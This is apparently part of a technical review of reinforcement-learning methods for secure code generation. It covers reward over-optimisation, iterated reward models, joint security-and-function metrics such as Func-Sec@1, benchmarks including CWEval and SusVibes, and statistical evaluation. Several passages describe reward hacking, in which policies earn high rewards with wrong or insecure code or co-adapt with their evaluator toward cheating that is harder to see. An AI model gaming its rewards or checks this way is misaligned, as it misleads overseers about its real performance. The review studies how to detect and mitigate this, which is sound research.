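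A sensible KL limit also depends on how much data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. A policy that stays close to the starting model can only become slightly more selective about its answers, which limits the gain through $K$. The comparisons contain information about a limited number of answers, which limits it through $M$. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, moving further brings no reliable benefit and risks over-optimisation.

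By this formula, increasing the data from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons justifies raising the KL limit by only 25% and yields about 12% more gain. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, but those experiments chose among sampled answers or reweighted them by score rather than training a policy by reinforcement learning. For a code model, the practical method is to plot held-out results against KL divergence in a short trial run and set the limit near the peak.

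### Renewing the reward during training

Stopping early leaves the reward's errors uncorrected. The alternative is to correct them by collecting programs from the current policy, labelling them, and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that covering the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, increases the gain in true reward by $\beta d \log k$. In the example above, retraining once, halfway to the peak, would raise the gain at $d = 2.72$ from 1.36 to 2.30. This assumes that every new reward model is as useful as the first, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

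Experiments show a smaller benefit. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained small language models over four rounds, collecting new labels from a gold model each time. Over-optimisation decreased but did not disappear, and for most methods the improvement slowed after three rounds. Training each reward model on the data from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the policy from its original weights each round was also reliable, while policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

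*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained models on mathematics problems and updated the reward model at every training step. It warns that if the reward model is fixed, a policy can learn to earn high scores with wrong answers, which can ruin the later stages of training. Models trained with the updates did better on several benchmarks than those trained without them, but the reported gain in average accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter model was only 0.54%.

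*Cooper* updates its reward model using a simple rule-based checker that compares final answers. The checker rejects many correct answers written in an unexpected form, but 96% of the answers it accepts are correct. *Cooper* uses a language model to rewrite an accepted answer so that it is wrong, then trains the reward model to score the original higher than the altered version.

A vulnerability reward model could learn from executed attacks in a similar way. A successful attack is strong evidence that a program is vulnerable. That program could be paired with a repaired version that resists the attack and still passes its tests, with the repaired version marked as the better one. The repaired versions would need more checking, because a program that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to others.

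New labels have to come from outside the reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and settle on cheating that is harder to see. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses a separate language model to read the rollouts that training is about to reinforce. When the language model finds the same suspicious pattern in several rollouts, it writes a rule against that pattern, and a judge applies the rule to later rollouts. This method responds to new problems without retraining the reward model, but only if the language model recognises them.

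Executed attacks also go out of date, because the policy can learn to resist FALCON's fixed probes. Le and colleagues propose renewing the probes periodically but have not tested this. New probes could target the defences the policy has recently learned, and keeping the old ones as well would discourage it from dropping earlier protections. The held-out tests should not be used to write new probes, because a policy trained on attacks copied from those tests would pass them without necessarily being more secure.

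## Judging whether the trained model is better

Reporting the share of secure programs and the share of working programs separately can hide a large difference between two models. Suppose they each write 100 programs, of which 60 are secure and 60 work:

| | Both | Only working | Only secure | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Model B | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The two models have the same scores, but Model A writes a usable program three times as often. In general, if a share $s$ of the programs is secure and a share $f$ works, the share that is both secure and working can be anywhere from $\max(0, s+f-1)$ to the smaller of $s$ and $f$.

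Measuring security and correctness together can reverse a ranking based on security alone. SVEN, a method from 2023, steers a model towards secure code with a learned prefix. (The SVEN collection of security fixes comes from the same work.) *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024) compares SVEN with the unmodified model on a task prone to cross-site scripting, in which a visitor's text runs as code in a web page. SVEN had a security rate of 100%, against 22.8% for the unmodified model. But only 4% of SVEN's programs were both secure and correct, against 18% of the unmodified model's.

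### Two joint measures

Func-Sec@1 and the Effective Safety Rate (ESR) both count a program only if it is secure. They differ in how they treat a program that passes some of its functional tests. For $N$ tasks with one program each, let $s_i$ be 1 if program $i$ is secure and 0 otherwise, and let $f_i$ be the share of functional tests it passes. Then

$$\text{Func-Sec@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i\,\mathbb{I}(f_i = 1), \qquad \text{ESR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i f_i$$

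Here are two models on four tasks:

| Programs | Secure | Functionality | Func-Sec@1 | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four pass every test, two are secure | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| All four are secure, each passes half its tests | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Both models have the same ESR, but the second has not completed any task. The empty `find_user`, which passes one of its two tests, adds 0.5 to the ESR sum and nothing to Func-Sec@1. ESR can show progress in a small model that rarely gets everything right, but Func-Sec@1 is the safer choice for deciding whether to use a model.

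If the model writes $n$ programs per task and $b_i$ of them pass both sets of tests, the measure extends to $k$ attempts:

$$\text{Func-Sec@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-b_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that all $k$ programs drawn from the $n$ fail. If two out of ten programs pass, a task contributes 20% at $k=1$ and 78% at $k=5$.

Scoring one attempt per task measures how well the model serves a programmer who accepts the first answer, while allowing many attempts (a large $k$) shows whether it can solve the task at all. The two results can change differently. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between the share of tasks with a working solution and the share with a working, secure one. From Qwen 3 to Qwen 3 Coder, the gap hardly changed at one attempt but widened by 7.4 points at 50.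 The newer model apparently could no longer solve some tasks securely at all, which a score based on single attempts would not reveal.

### What the benchmarks run

The reliability of a joint score depends on the checks behind it, which differ widely. CyberSecEval matches source code against known insecure patterns. CWEval, by Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025), runs each program on ordinary and hostile inputs. SecCodeBench-V2, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built from vulnerabilities in Alibaba's code, tests code on both kinds of input inside small projects. SusVibes, from *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tests agents that add features to large projects.

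| Benchmark | What the model writes | Check on function | Check on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval | Code for a prompt | None of its own | Pattern matching |
| CWEval | 119 functions in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python | Executed tests | Executed attacks |
| SecCodeBench-V2 | 98 functions to write or repair, over half in Java | Executed tests, with up to three retries | Executed attacks, or a vote among language models |
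| SusVibes | 186 features for existing Python projects | The projects' own tests | Tests from the original security fixes, some revised |

Wu and colleagues calculate ESR on CyberSecEval from a pattern matcher's results and a language model's grades together, and on CWEval from executed tests.

Pattern matching also misses vulnerabilities. Santos de Moura and colleagues report that CyberSecEval's detector finds 79% of those people find by hand. CodeQL did far worse on code from GitHub Copilot, finding the weakness under test in 18% of programs, while manual inspection found it in 74%.

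CWEval gives the model a function signature, the permitted imports and a comment that describes the job but doesn't mention security. Each task has two reference programs. One passes only the functional tests, and the other also passes the security test. Together they confirm that a working program can fail the security test and that a secure solution exists.

SecCodeBench-V2 runs the security check only on programs that pass the functional tests. If a program fails them, the model receives the error messages and can try again, so SecCodeBench-V2 scores are not directly comparable with first-attempt scores on CWEval. A panel of language models judges problems that tests often can't settle, such as weak cryptography and passwords written into the code. Chen and colleagues drew the cases from private code to reduce the chance that models had already been trained on the answers.

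Zhao and colleagues built each SusVibes task by taking a real project as it was just before its developers fixed a vulnerability, then removing the vulnerable feature. An agent must write the feature again from a description that omits the security problem. The vulnerable original must pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the fixed version must pass both. People also checked that the security tests did not depend on the developers' particular fix, which left 186 of 200 candidate tasks. The reference solution changes 175 lines on average.

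*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) uses the same real vulnerabilities in tasks of three sizes, asking the agent to fill in the affected code, write whole files or rebuild the source tree. This should help separate the difficulty of the vulnerability from the size of the task.

On SusVibes, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode produced functional solutions for 173 tasks (93.01%), but solutions that were both functional and secure for only 53 (28.49%). About 69% of the functional solutions were therefore insecure. The agent software also affects the results. Le and colleagues tested the same model in OpenCode and two other programs, and the averages across all three were 68.82% functional and 20.25% both functional and secure.

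GPT-5.4 passed 77.55% of the individual security tests on average, so an agent can pass most of the security tests and still complete only a fifth of the tasks securely.

### How large a gain has to be

On CWEval's 119 tasks, training with SecCoderX raised the number of secure programs from 28 to 29 for CodeLlama-7B, from 39 to 50 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and from 40 to 46 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

A different set of 119 similar tasks would have given somewhat different results. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a rate $p$ on $N$ tasks it is

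$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.33 \times 0.67}{119}} \approx 0.043$$

or 4.3 percentage points. If the two models had answered separate sets of tasks, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 6 points, or seven tasks. By that standard, gains of 1 and 6 tasks are within ordinary variation, and even the gain of 11 is only about one and a half standard errors.

SecCoderX's safety gains on CyberSecEval, between 6 and 9 points, are more precise than the uncertain figures based on executed attacks, because CyberSecEval is a larger benchmark. But CyberSecEval checks code by pattern matching, and its size doesn't correct errors in that check.

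### Pairing tasks and repeating the training

Both versions of a model answer the same tasks, so there is a better comparison than the one above. A paired comparison ignores the tasks on which the verdict stays the same and counts how many improved and how many got worse. If training made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The table shows how the same net gain can be strong or weak evidence:

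| Net gain | Tasks improved | Tasks worsened | Chance of a difference this large without a real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 3% |
| 6 | 16 | 10 | 33% |
| 11 | 11 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 11 | 25 | 14 | 11% |

These splits are invented, because the actual split can't be determined from the totals for SecCoderX. A table of outcomes for every task would show it and take little space.

Pairing results by task also shows losses that a total hides. When Zhao and colleagues had an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet list the likely weaknesses before writing any code, the number of solutions that were both functional and secure rose from 22 to 27 out of 186. Their task-by-task comparison shows that more insecure solutions became secure, but some solutions that had been secure and functional stopped working. The number of working solutions fell from 106 to 93.

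Testing both models on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks a study needs. Suppose training raises the true pass rate from 33% to 38% and changes the result on a fifth of the tasks. A paired study then needs about 620 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. A study that tests the models on separate tasks would need about 1,430 for each model.

Sampling more programs per task helps as well, since a single program can only pass or fail, even if the model solves the task half the time. Santos de Moura and colleagues drew 100 programs per task and compared models task by task. With the same 119 tasks, they could distinguish a 3.7-point change in one model family's gap from random variation. However, they made 28 comparisons between model versions at the 5% level, so one or two could look significant by chance. Extra samples also can't make up for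 weaknesses or languages that the tasks don't cover.

A training run's result also depends on luck. The seed, the number that starts the software's random choices, affects which programs the model samples and therefore what it learns. Researchers should train several times with different seeds and report every run. If three runs gain 6, 1 and 5 points, the average gain is 4, but the 95% interval extends from about −3 to 11. Three runs can reveal that one result was lucky, but they are too few to measure a small gain precisely.

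### Keeping the judge independent

Training favors programs that satisfy the reward, including incorrect programs that the reward accepts by mistake. If the same check grades the finished model, those programs still count as successes, and adding more tasks or seeds will not reveal the error.

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) shows that an analyser's verdict can be far from the result of running the code. The researchers audited SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec. PromSec rewrites prompts repeatedly until an analyser finds no weaknesses in the resulting code. The analyser Bandit classed 88% of PromSec's programs as secure, and all nine changes the researchers made to PromSec's inputs raised that figure.

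They then evaluated all three methods on Python tasks with executable tests for both function and security. They used the original prompts and two altered versions. One reversed security advice, such as changing "validate inputs" to "disable input validation", and the other rewrote instructions as a beginner's informal questions. The table compares the percentage of programs that CodeQL classified as secure with the percentage that passed the tests.

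| Method | CodeQL, original | Reversed advice | Beginner's question | Tests, original | Reversed advice | Beginner's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3 | 61.0 | 49.6 | 5.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| SafeCoder | 64.8 | 71.8 | 37.3 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| PromSec | 98.5 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 13.3 | 3.1 | 4.8 |

CodeQL's results for PromSec barely changed when the prompts changed, but the share of programs that passed the tests fell by more than half. With the original prompts, 60% of PromSec's programs did not work, compared with 76% with the beginner's questions. In one case, the code was sound but lacked the function the task required, so no test could call it.

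The beginner's questions are a fairer test of robustness, since a model told to disable validation may just be following instructions. Part of SafeCoder's drop came from missing answers, as it produced code for 73.4% of the original prompts but only 45.7% of the beginner's questions.

Tessa and colleagues emphasise a different set of figures, from 3% to 17%, for programs that pass the tests and also satisfy two analysers and GPT-4o. Those figures can't be right as described, because some are higher than the pass rate on the tests alone. For SafeCoder with the original prompts, for example, the combined figure is 10.2%, but the pass rate on the tests is 3.0%. The combined figures for SVEN and SafeCoder match GPT-4o's verdicts almost exactly.

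The audit covers older models, mainly CodeGen with up to 6 billion parameters, CodeLlama-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and none of the three methods uses online reinforcement learning. It gives no results for the untrained models on the joint tests, so readers can't tell how much of the poor performance the methods caused. Its test of rewording is still relevant to SecCoderX, because a single language model wrote all 24,000 training tasks, and the policy could have learned to write secure code mainly for requests in that model's style.

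### Large models and agents

The models trained with security rewards are small by current standards. They range from 0.5 billion parameters (REAL's smallest) to 32 billion (PurpCode's largest), and those trained with SecCoderX and FALCON have 3 or 7 billion. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion.

Larger models still have room to improve. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models on CWEval. Among the newest flagship models, the share of programs that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. About 94% of Gemini's programs worked, so roughly 66% both worked and were secure.

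An average can also hide a weakness that has got worse. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheaper model, was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 most troublesome weakness types. Several companies' newest models introduced a flaw by treating a user's search text as a regular expression (a pattern for matching text), where earlier models had used a plain text search. A hostile regular expression can keep the program busy for a very long time.

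The programming language also affects how secure the programs are. Among working programs that check signed login tokens, 73% of those in Go were insecure, compared with only 4% of those in Python. The Python library requires the program to name the permitted algorithm before it will read a token, which accounts for much of the difference. A security score for Python alone may therefore be a poor guide to security in other languages.

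For agents working on whole projects, most of the recent progress has been in making the code work. In the original SusVibes results, the best agent for functionality, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks and code that was both working and secure for 11.8%. DeepSeek V4 Pro later averaged 81.9% and 20.8% across three agent programs. The share of working solutions that were also secure rose only from about 21% to 25%.

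Improvements on short functions may not carry over to larger projects. Le and colleagues tested repair with FALCON's feedback on benchmarks other than CWEval. Func-Sec@1 rose by 22.5 to 24.0 points on SecCodeBench-V2 but by only 3.2 to 5.0 points on SusVibes. A reward that helps a 7-billion-parameter model write secure functions therefore needs separate testing on a large model or an agent.

### An acceptance checklist

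Before replacing the original model with the trained one, check that:

1. Func-Sec@1 has risen on held-out tasks, and general coding ability has not fallen below a limit set before training.
2. The final tests run the code and share no detector, attack inputs or tasks with the reward.
3. The results list which tasks improved and which got worse, and a paired test makes chance an unlikely explanation.
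4. The gain appears in at least three training runs, with every run reported.
5. It also appears when the requests are reworded.
6. No important weakness type or programming language has become less secure.
7. The test tasks resemble the intended use, with whole projects for an agent.
8. A security expert has read a sample of the programs, including some that newly pass and some that newly fail.
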